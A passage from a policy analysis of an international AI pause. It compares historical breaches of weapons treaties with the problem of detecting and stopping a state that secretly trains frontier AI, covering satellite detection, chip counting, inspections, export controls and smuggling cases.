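China could plausibly overtake the United States within a year or two of an American halt. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate's foreign relations committee that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". Anthropic warns that Chinese developers could be competitive near the frontier by 2028 if the United States doesn't build on its lead. If China's largest training runs were a tenth the size of the frontier's, the same calculation shows them catching up in 2.1 years at 3× a year, or 1.3 years at 6×. Both estimates are probably too long, since Chinese models already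 trail by only a few months.

Trump's objection is therefore strong against a long American halt that China doesn't join, but weaker against what most supporters of a slowdown propose. Astral Codex Ten estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race with China by perhaps 1% or 2%, and notes that even the campaign group Pause AI wants a treaty that China signs. China hasn't offered to sign one. NDTV Profit reports that its foreign ministry responded to the September debate by criticising "fearmongering" and calling for open and inclusive development.

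No outsider state could overtake the leaders within Amodei's two years unless it stole a model or a frontier laboratory moved there. The state in the example has more compute for a single run than South Korea gave each team in its contest. Even so, at 6× a year it would draw level after the two years were over. At the rate of about 10× that Anson Ho guesses, it would need 1.7 years to draw level and longer to get ahead. The United States and China could probably slow down together for a year or two without getting the rest of the world to join. In a five-year pause, however, this outsider would catch up more than a year before the end, even at 3× a year.

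## What happened when states broke earlier weapons norms?

A long pause in AI development would depend on governments keeping a promise for years while the reward for breaking it grew. Governments have made similar promises about weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and every other member promised not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects those other members to check that they aren't turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. Conventions of 1972 and 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons altogether. Most states have kept these promises. A few broke them or never made them, and some of those faced much heavier consequences than others.

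### Cheating from inside a treaty

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and let IAEA inspectors visit the nuclear sites it declared. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a much larger effort to enrich uranium in secret. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors visited regularly, but they went only to the buildings Iraq had declared. They discovered the secret programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council let them search anywhere. Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of one team as it photographed lorries taking enrichment equipment away. UN teams then destroyed the programme. The IAEA also wrote a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, but it binds only the 140 or so states that have accepted it, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

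Libya joined the NPT in 1975, five years after it started trying to get a nuclear bomb. In the 1990s it began buying centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a smuggling network. Western intelligence services had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi, who was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, gave up the programme that December, and the United States eased its sanctions. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

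The Soviet Union committed probably the largest violation of all. It helped write the 1972 convention on biological weapons, then expanded its programme through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention has no inspectors, and Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Soviet Union never faced serious punishment for the violation. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

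### Leaving, or never joining

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and told IAEA inspectors in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and declared in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice a decade earlier. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within days.

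The draft AI treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website tries to close this route. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters before leaving, and the other members could still act against it afterwards. A government set on building superintelligence would be very unlikely to surrender its chips first, but its refusal would give the other members up to a year's warning before it could legally leave.

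India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries agreed on stricter rules for nuclear sales. The United States imposed sanctions after India tested again in 1998, but lifted most of them within about three years. In 2008 the exporters exempted India from their main restriction.

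Pakistan's nuclear weapons program started with centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took home from a job in the Netherlands. The United States cut off aid in 1979, then restored it because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It cut off aid again in 1990, when it no longer needed that help, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Israel secretly built a nuclear bomb in 1967, using a reactor from France, and has never confirmed it. American officials suspected Israel was building one, but the United States stopped pressing Israel about it in 1969.

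South Africa also stayed outside the treaty while it built six bombs. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected its test site in the Kalahari desert, and both superpowers pressed South Africa to cancel a planned test. It closed the site but kept building bombs. In 1989 its government decided to dismantle the weapons, and it disclosed them publicly in 1993.

Syria had accepted the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons but hadn't joined the 1993 convention, which also bans owning them. In August 2013 an attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American count, and UN investigators confirmed that sarin was used. The United States threatened air strikes, then made a deal with Russia under which Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Syria evidently kept some back, because its air force used sarin again in 2017. The United States fired missiles at the airbase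 involved, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria.

### Iran and the cost of bombing

Iran remains a member of the NPT. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67%, but the United States abandoned it in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235, the part that sustains a chain reaction, as enough for one bomb, so this was enough for about ten (440.9 × 0.6 / 25). Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, but reaching 60% takes roughly 99% of the enrichment work needed to get there.

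On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations, because it hadn't explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites a second time. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire in November.

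Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA inspected sites in Iran almost every day. Iran has since refused to let it into the bombed plants, and on 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it couldn't verify where the uranium was or rule out its diversion, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. It has never inspected a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran announced shortly before the first war.

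The legal process moved far more slowly than the bombing. The IAEA's board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), and voted to do so only on 9 September 2026. Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In late November a senior Iranian lawmaker said parliament had bills ready for leaving the NPT if the country's leaders decided to, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

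Nobody can say yet whether the strikes prevented an Iranian bomb. They made enrichment harder, but they also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge about Iran's nuclear material. Iran complains that its enemies use inspections as legal cover for attacks, and both wars did follow IAEA findings. A government deciding whether to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would probably have the same worry.

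### Why so few states got the bomb

Famous violations are a poor guide to how often defection succeeds, since most states that explored nuclear weapons never acquired them. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Sixteen or 17 of them launched one (two summaries of the paper disagree), and ten acquired weapons. Nine states have them today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 might have nuclear weapons capabilities by the 1970s.

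In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans lists 17 nuclear weapons programmes. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, in about 17 years on average, even though the science was old by then and most of these states had already run a research reactor. Hymans blames political leaders for the later failures and delays. Building a bomb requires meticulous work from many scientists and engineers, and he argues that rulers of states with weak institutions tend to interfere in ways that destroy their staff's professionalism.

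The times behind Hymans's averages vary widely. Among the three later successes, South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Bad management also can't fully explain the failures, because foreign pressure or force helped end the programmes in South Korea, Iraq and Syria. He could reply that Iraq had been trying for nine years when the Gulf War stopped it, and that a better-run programme would have finished by then.

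Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, considers sanctions more effective. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that they have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme already running but have kept many others from starting. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions believable. States that relied on the United States for trade or protection had too much to lose, so only isolated governments that sanctions could hardly hurt still started programmes.

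This is a selection effect. Suppose that six isolated states start programmes, and sanctions stop one of them. Another 14 states depend on the United States and never start. If x of those 14 would have started without the threat, then sanctions prevented or stopped this share of all the programmes there would have been:

(x + 1) / (x + 6)

The share is 17% if x is 0, 50% if x is 4 and 75% if x is 14. Someone who counts only the sanctions governments imposed will get 17% whatever the value of x.

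Miller uses data from 1950 to 2000 to compare states that depended heavily on the United States with other states. The dependent states became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the threat of American sanctions became credible. The threat may not fully explain this change, because at about the same time, after India's 1974 test, Washington also renewed its promises to defend its allies, which gave them less need for a bomb. But South Korea and Taiwan had strong security reasons to want one and still gave up under American pressure. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds that the threat of sanctions can stop a running programme if the state is dependent and had underestimated the chance of being sanctioned.

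Attempts to build a nuclear bomb in secret have also mostly failed. South Africa was the only one of ten states to succeed, according to a 2024 NDU Press review of Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb*, and even South Africa failed to hide its test site. Robison and colleagues found that a state becomes more likely to be attacked as it gets closer to a bomb, and much less likely once it has one, so states that are caught early run a serious risk.

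### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear comparison works best for materials. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, a large AI model needs thousands of advanced chips, and few countries can make the fissile material or the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft agreement allows for any training run.

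AI chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation and an inspector can't tell a dangerous chip from a harmless one. The fuel at Iran's Bushehr power station is enriched to 4.5%, so inspectors can confirm that it's useless in a bomb by measuring it. In contrast, a cluster that runs a hospital's software can later train a forbidden model without any change to the hardware.

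Software is also much easier to copy. Khan sold Libya a bomb design as well as centrifuges, but Libya still had no usable bomb material when it gave up its weapons program. If he had sold it the weights of a trained model, Libya would have had a working copy once it downloaded them. Chip controls can't undo that kind of transfer, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that it has no nuclear equivalent.

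Most governments could renounce nuclear weapons without giving up anything their citizens used, and the NPT promised them help with nuclear power in return. A limit on AI training would restrict a technology that businesses, hospitals and armies want. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from more practical rules for each sector. This is persuasive for ordinary uses of AI but less so for a model that could cause a catastrophe, since rules for banks and hospitals wouldn't stop a government from training one.

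Nuclear tests are hard to hide because seismometers around the world pick up the explosions. A training run produces no comparable signal, and a state could use the finished model for years without announcing it. AI is more like biological weapons in this respect. The Soviet program Biopreparat looked like a pharmaceutical business from outside, and it took a defector to expose it.

The number of suppliers also matters. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of nuclear weapons by the interaction of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the powers that block sales. Both superpowers worked to block sales. The most advanced chips come from even fewer companies than nuclear equipment does, so a chip embargo might work better than nuclear export controls did. By contrast, model weights are available from many suppliers because many companies publish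 them.

AI costs are also falling much faster. In 1963 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, expected many more countries to go nuclear if the cost of doing so fell by a factor of two to five. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year on a slow estimate, which amounts to fivefold in about 18 months. The exporting countries had decades to tighten their nuclear rules after each failure, but the parties to an AI agreement would have far less time to correct theirs.

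### Which states the lessons fit

Miller's findings apply most clearly to countries such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which depend on the United States for both chips and security. Washington could keep them from starting a forbidden project by threatening to cut off their chips, if it made the threat before they had invested much in the project. States that followed the rules would also have to be sure of keeping their supplies, so a blanket order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 gives them no reason to comply.

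The record is discouraging for efforts to restrain North Korea, Iran and Russia, which have already lost most of what sanctions could take away. Hymans's findings suggest that their leaders might manage a large AI programme badly, but a state can avoid much of that difficulty by downloading a model that others have already built.

India's experience suggests that if a large country never signs an agreement, other states would probably punish it for a while, then make an exception because they wanted its trade and its help against a rival.

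None of this would restrain the leading powers themselves, as the Soviet biological programme showed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the Soviet Union refused, apparently because it thought the plan would preserve the American lead. The NPT became possible two decades later, when both countries had large arsenals and wanted to keep others from getting them. The United States and China have no common policy on AI. The United States restricts chip exports, and China encourages its companies to give their models away.

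## Could other states detect a secret AI programme?

Other states would have to look for a secret AI programme's chips, its buildings and the people who work in it, because it would leave no radioactive traces for inspectors to sample. Their chances of detecting the programme depend mostly on how many chips it needs.

### Three tasks for inspectors

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the rule that if someone has enough computing power to break an agreement, someone else must monitor that computing power. (A GPU is the type of chip most developers use to train AI.) Inspectors therefore have three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored building, and finding chips that are already hidden. The eight proposals the paper compares focus on chips that inspectors already know about.

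Those are also the easiest to control. Inspectors would work inside the data centre, watch it through tamper-proof cameras, measure the chips' power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the same results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator could switch the chips off and inspectors could confirm that they stayed off. This works for a cluster of any size, although a lower size limit means monitoring more clusters, which costs more. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, so they don't cover the case where a government expels the inspectors.

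New chips can be tracked because so few companies make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre, and if the tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is impossible today because it would be too large and complex.

Nobody tracks chips this closely yet. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Trade statistics contain clues. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But such clues tend to appear long after the chips have arrived.

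Tracking also needs the cooperation of every government with chip factories. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). China therefore holds many of the records inspectors would need. Most outsider states would be easier to track, because their chips come from abroad and the sellers keep records.

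### What satellites can see

Inspectors would still have to find the chips that a state bought before tracking began. Analysts recognise AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

The most revealing feature of a secret data centre is its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but produce about 10 megawatts of heat, which normally requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary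 air conditioning.

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a limit, because a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may do better than one researcher with public images.

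Any search also produces false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a detection program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms, perhaps to find one hidden site.

Electricity use is another clue, because a data centre draws a steady load day and night. One H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, and Scher and colleagues note that satellites can pick out the transmission lines that feed large sites. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. Electricity records work best alongside images, because together they can reveal an ordinary-looking building that uses far more power than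 it should. Inspectors need the electricity company's help to see the records.

A government that deliberately hides a site could weaken most of these signals. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other states couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. Even sites that nobody is hiding can go unnoticed. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

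### Counting chips instead

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites. A few modest data centres could then do the work of a large one.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* to show how complete such a count can be when it relies on public information. Of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, 15.7 million, or 78%, belong to companies that Epoch AI can name. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, counted as a group, and 3.36 million to everyone else.

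Koopmanschap and Barten describe Epoch AI's work as tracing chips to their owners, but it is less exact than that. Epoch AI counts computing power, so one of Google's newest chips counts as 2.3 H100s. It estimates each owner's share of the manufacturers' sales from company reports, press reports and analysts' estimates, and nobody has followed the individual chips. Its figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, so Epoch AI presumably attributes some of them to owners elsewhere. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total computing power.

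Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, with more work, investigators could trace all but about a million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. A member of the MIRI Technical Governance Team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 would go undetected under the team's draft agreement, and that the number would fall as chips wore out. This is not a pessimistic guess, since even the higher figure would require inspectors to find 97.5% of the world's AI computing power.

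### What a hidden cluster could train

How much these gaps matter depends on where an agreement sets its limit. A cluster of N H100s working at 40% of peak speed reaches a limit of C FLOP after

C / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the size at which satellite detection begins to fail, would perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 1.25 × 10^26 in a year.

Four of the eight proposals would ban all training above a set limit. Scher and colleagues set it at 10^24 FLOP, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call their plan a "pause button", set it at 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set it at 10^27 FLOP.

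| Limit (FLOP) | Proposal | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 3 days | 80 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 29 days | 800 |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 7.9 years | 79,000 |

Satellites would have a good chance of detecting a breach of the highest limit, because a state trying to break it quickly would need a site that is hard to hide. But 80 H100s would be enough to break the lowest limit, and satellites could not detect that few, so Scher and colleagues rely heavily on counting chips.

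A high limit is easier to police because it forbids less. Both of the 10^27 proposals would allow a licensed developer to carry out a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. They require licences above 10^25, so inspectors trying to catch unlicensed training would again be looking for about 800 H100s. As methods improve, governments would have to lower any limit, which would move them up the table towards clusters too small for them to detect.

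The top of the MIRI author's range is 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents. A government that held all of them and could use them together would pass even the highest limit, 10^27 FLOP, in about two months. It seems more likely, though, that many owners would hold a few each.

### People who might talk

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check what large computing clusters are doing, and think that each could be enough on its own if fully developed. Three need equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of this equipment. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which need far less preparation.

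A large programme employs many people who could reveal it. If each person who knows about the programme has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% for a programme of 200 people but only 18% for one of 20. The real figures could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and could threaten their families. Biopreparat employed thousands of people and still hid its true scale for years.

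*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests encouraging whistleblowers by offering them money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could also watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals.

A tip is more useful if inspectors can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power, so a similar clause in an AI agreement might not do much on its own.

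### Checking research as well as chips

An agreement that limited only chips would weaken as researchers found ways to do more with fewer of them, so Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce limits on research. But researchers with fewer than eight H100 chips could have made about half of the innovations that Barnett studied, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

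Researchers are easier to find than such small clusters. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research. Inspectors could interview them, or work permanently inside the companies that employ them, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Software could scan a company's code and report only apparent violations, so inspectors wouldn't have to see the company's trade secrets.

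Many ideas fail at large scale, so a secret team would also want a big cluster to test its own ideas. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run on monitored chips, they could spot undeclared methods. This wouldn't stop a team with a hidden cluster big enough for the tests.

Many of these checks would stop working if AI systems took over the research, as frontier developers intend. The checks depend on human researchers, who might go into exile with their families or appear on lists of conference speakers. A secret programme would then need hardly any people, only hidden chips, which Scher already considers the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could use the same powers to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research.

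### Inspections that reveal too much

A government might keep every promise and still refuse inspections, because a data centre that could train a forbidden model may also do secret military work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support its armed forces. An enemy could use this information in a war.

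Better technology only partly helps, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting other secrets from the same data. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying shares less information, so its rival becomes less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access, which increases the state's fear of spying.

Politicians can also exploit the doubt that remains. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a scientific finding. The two governments didn't agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests. Daley expects opponents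 of an AI agreement to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it.

He would design inspections to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state is complying, and let that state check what the inspectors collected and kept. He would also have the two sides test the methods together before negotiating. But he admits nobody knows whether such safeguards would hold up against a hostile government.

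In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful and explain how a confidential inspection could work. While a data centre trains a model, its equipment produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data. The code doesn't reveal the data, and no other data will match it. Later the state sends the data itself to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes, test whether the training followed the rules, and release only the verdict.

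This would largely address the fear of spying, but it can't detect chips that a state hasn't declared. It also isn't ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Some of the equipment might take only months to design and install, because it attaches to the network and doesn't require new AI chips.

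Verification does not have to be perfect. In 1988 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union by saying that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". In Gan's model of a pause, a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time was enough to deter cheating. Daley suggests that the United States and China could begin with a more modest deal, in which each declares its large training runs in advance without having to limit them. But he doubts that a country would accept even this if it expected a lead in AI to be decisive.

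### A state that never signed

A state outside the agreement wouldn't let inspectors in, so other governments would have to rely on satellites, spies and chip companies' sales records. Harack and colleagues think these methods can show a country's activities in broad outline, such as its investment in computing and electricity, but can't reliably show what its computers are doing.

That would probably reveal an outsider state assembling 10,000 H100s, because it would have to buy the chips abroad and build a data centre to house them. It wouldn't reveal a state assembling 80, or the few dozen that can run a downloaded model.

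The timing also favours the defector. Ten thousand H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in only three days, so an agency that noticed the training would probably be too late to stop the state from finishing and copying the model. Construction gives more warning, because data centres take months or years to come into use and satellites can show land being cleared and roofs being built. But other governments would then have to decide how to respond before the state had broken any rule.

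## What could other states do to stop a defector?

The mildest response to a suspicious data centre is to give its government a reason not to finish it. If that fails, other states can withhold chips, impose sanctions, sabotage the project or bomb it. But the states best able to ignore the milder measures also tend to be too dangerous to bomb.

### Offering a share

Under the agreement proposed by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, members would share computing clusters and be free to develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing diseases, designing drugs or driving cars. The team also wants to keep the cost of membership low. Monitoring the states that stay outside is expensive for a small country without much of an intelligence service, so the team expects the United States and China to do most of it in the early years, when there are the most outsiders to watch.

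Offers of this kind have a mixed record. The 1994 deal with North Korea froze the country's plutonium production for eight years but apparently didn't stop it from secretly enriching uranium.

An offer of peaceful access to AI is worth less to a government that can already download models for free. In the earlier example, peaceful access worth 0.6 lowered the risk of catastrophe that a government would accept from 9% to about 4%. If open-weight models already give the government two-thirds of that benefit whether or not it joins, the offer is worth only 0.2, and the government would accept a risk of up to about 7%. Members would do better to offer things that can't be downloaded, such as computing power and trained engineers.

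Even a generous offer won't do much to dissuade a government that wants AI because it fears a neighbour. Shared computing, for example, gives it no advantage if the neighbour gets the same share.

### Withholding chips

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, so China provides the best evidence of how well an embargo works. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power through 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) adds the chips that Chinese companies use remotely and concludes that the two together probably make up almost half.

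The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. SemiAnalysis doesn't give a chip count, but the total would be about a million H100s if the figure includes cooling, and could be 1.5 to 2.1 million newer chips if it covers only the chips themselves.

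Court cases show how smugglers allegedly get around export controls. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over servers made by Supermicro. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers, and $510 million worth went on to Alibaba in China. Prosecutors say the defendants fooled auditors by setting out substitute servers and moving the identification labels onto them. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The paperwork gave Japan as the destination, but 74 of the servers reached China.

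At eight chips per server, those 74 servers held nearly 600 chips, a trivial number for China. But 80 H100s could exceed the MIRI team's training limit within a year, so one shipment of this size would be plenty for a small defector. Controls that keep China short of chips can still let through enough for a much smaller programme.

Enforcement also depends on companies that make money from the sales. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that it also smuggled chips. Megaspeed says the claims about it "are not supported by verifiable evidence", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole?*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling.

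*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes requiring sellers to report every resale and chips to verify their location. A chip can do this by exchanging signals with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it. A chip could then disable itself if the check showed it was in the wrong country. Existing Nvidia chips might need only an update to their built-in software, but Scher and colleagues point out that the owners could decline to install it.

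Other states may be able to detect smuggled chips after a defector has used them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, claims that a model's starting weights form a pattern that depends on the type of chip, and that traces of this pattern survive training. According to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), he says this shows that four Chinese developers trained their newest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China. The claim is surprising and he announced it on social media, so it needs independent checking. If it holds up, investigators could examine any model a defector published and learn which type of chip it was trained on.

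An embargo works slowly even if no chips get through. The MIRI team expects the chips in non-member states to wear out and become obsolete, but better methods can more than offset this loss. If a state lost a fifth of its chips each year while methods improved threefold annually, its effective computing power would grow 2.4-fold a year (0.8 × 3). If limits on research held the annual improvement to 1.5-fold, effective computing power would grow by 20% a year.

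China could also become a supplier. The MIRI team thinks it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies all refused to help. If China didn't join that refusal, a defector could buy hardware there. China is short of chips itself and probably wouldn't spare many, but a small programme doesn't need many.

### The American rule of November 2026

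The United States introduced a rule on 19 November 2026 that is intended to block remote access to computing power. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will rent more than the computing power of about 750 H100 chips to a company from China or another listed country.

A data centre can't avoid the rule by splitting work among several buildings, because sites that share computing work count as one. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre starts renting them to the wrong customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the government will presume that its supplier knows about any forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

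The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their transactions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from them. Malaysia has said its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

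Washington could use these controls against a new defector quite quickly, because the rule includes a procedure for adding countries. But the rule has gaps. Ten unconnected data centres could apparently each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, as long as it didn't train one model across them. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes, so a later administration could approve applications that this one would refuse. The rule also removes an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight, although the government had never enforced that control.

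The larger problem is diplomatic. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the thaw between Washington and Beijing. A worldwide embargo on a defector would need China's help, but China is the main target of existing controls.

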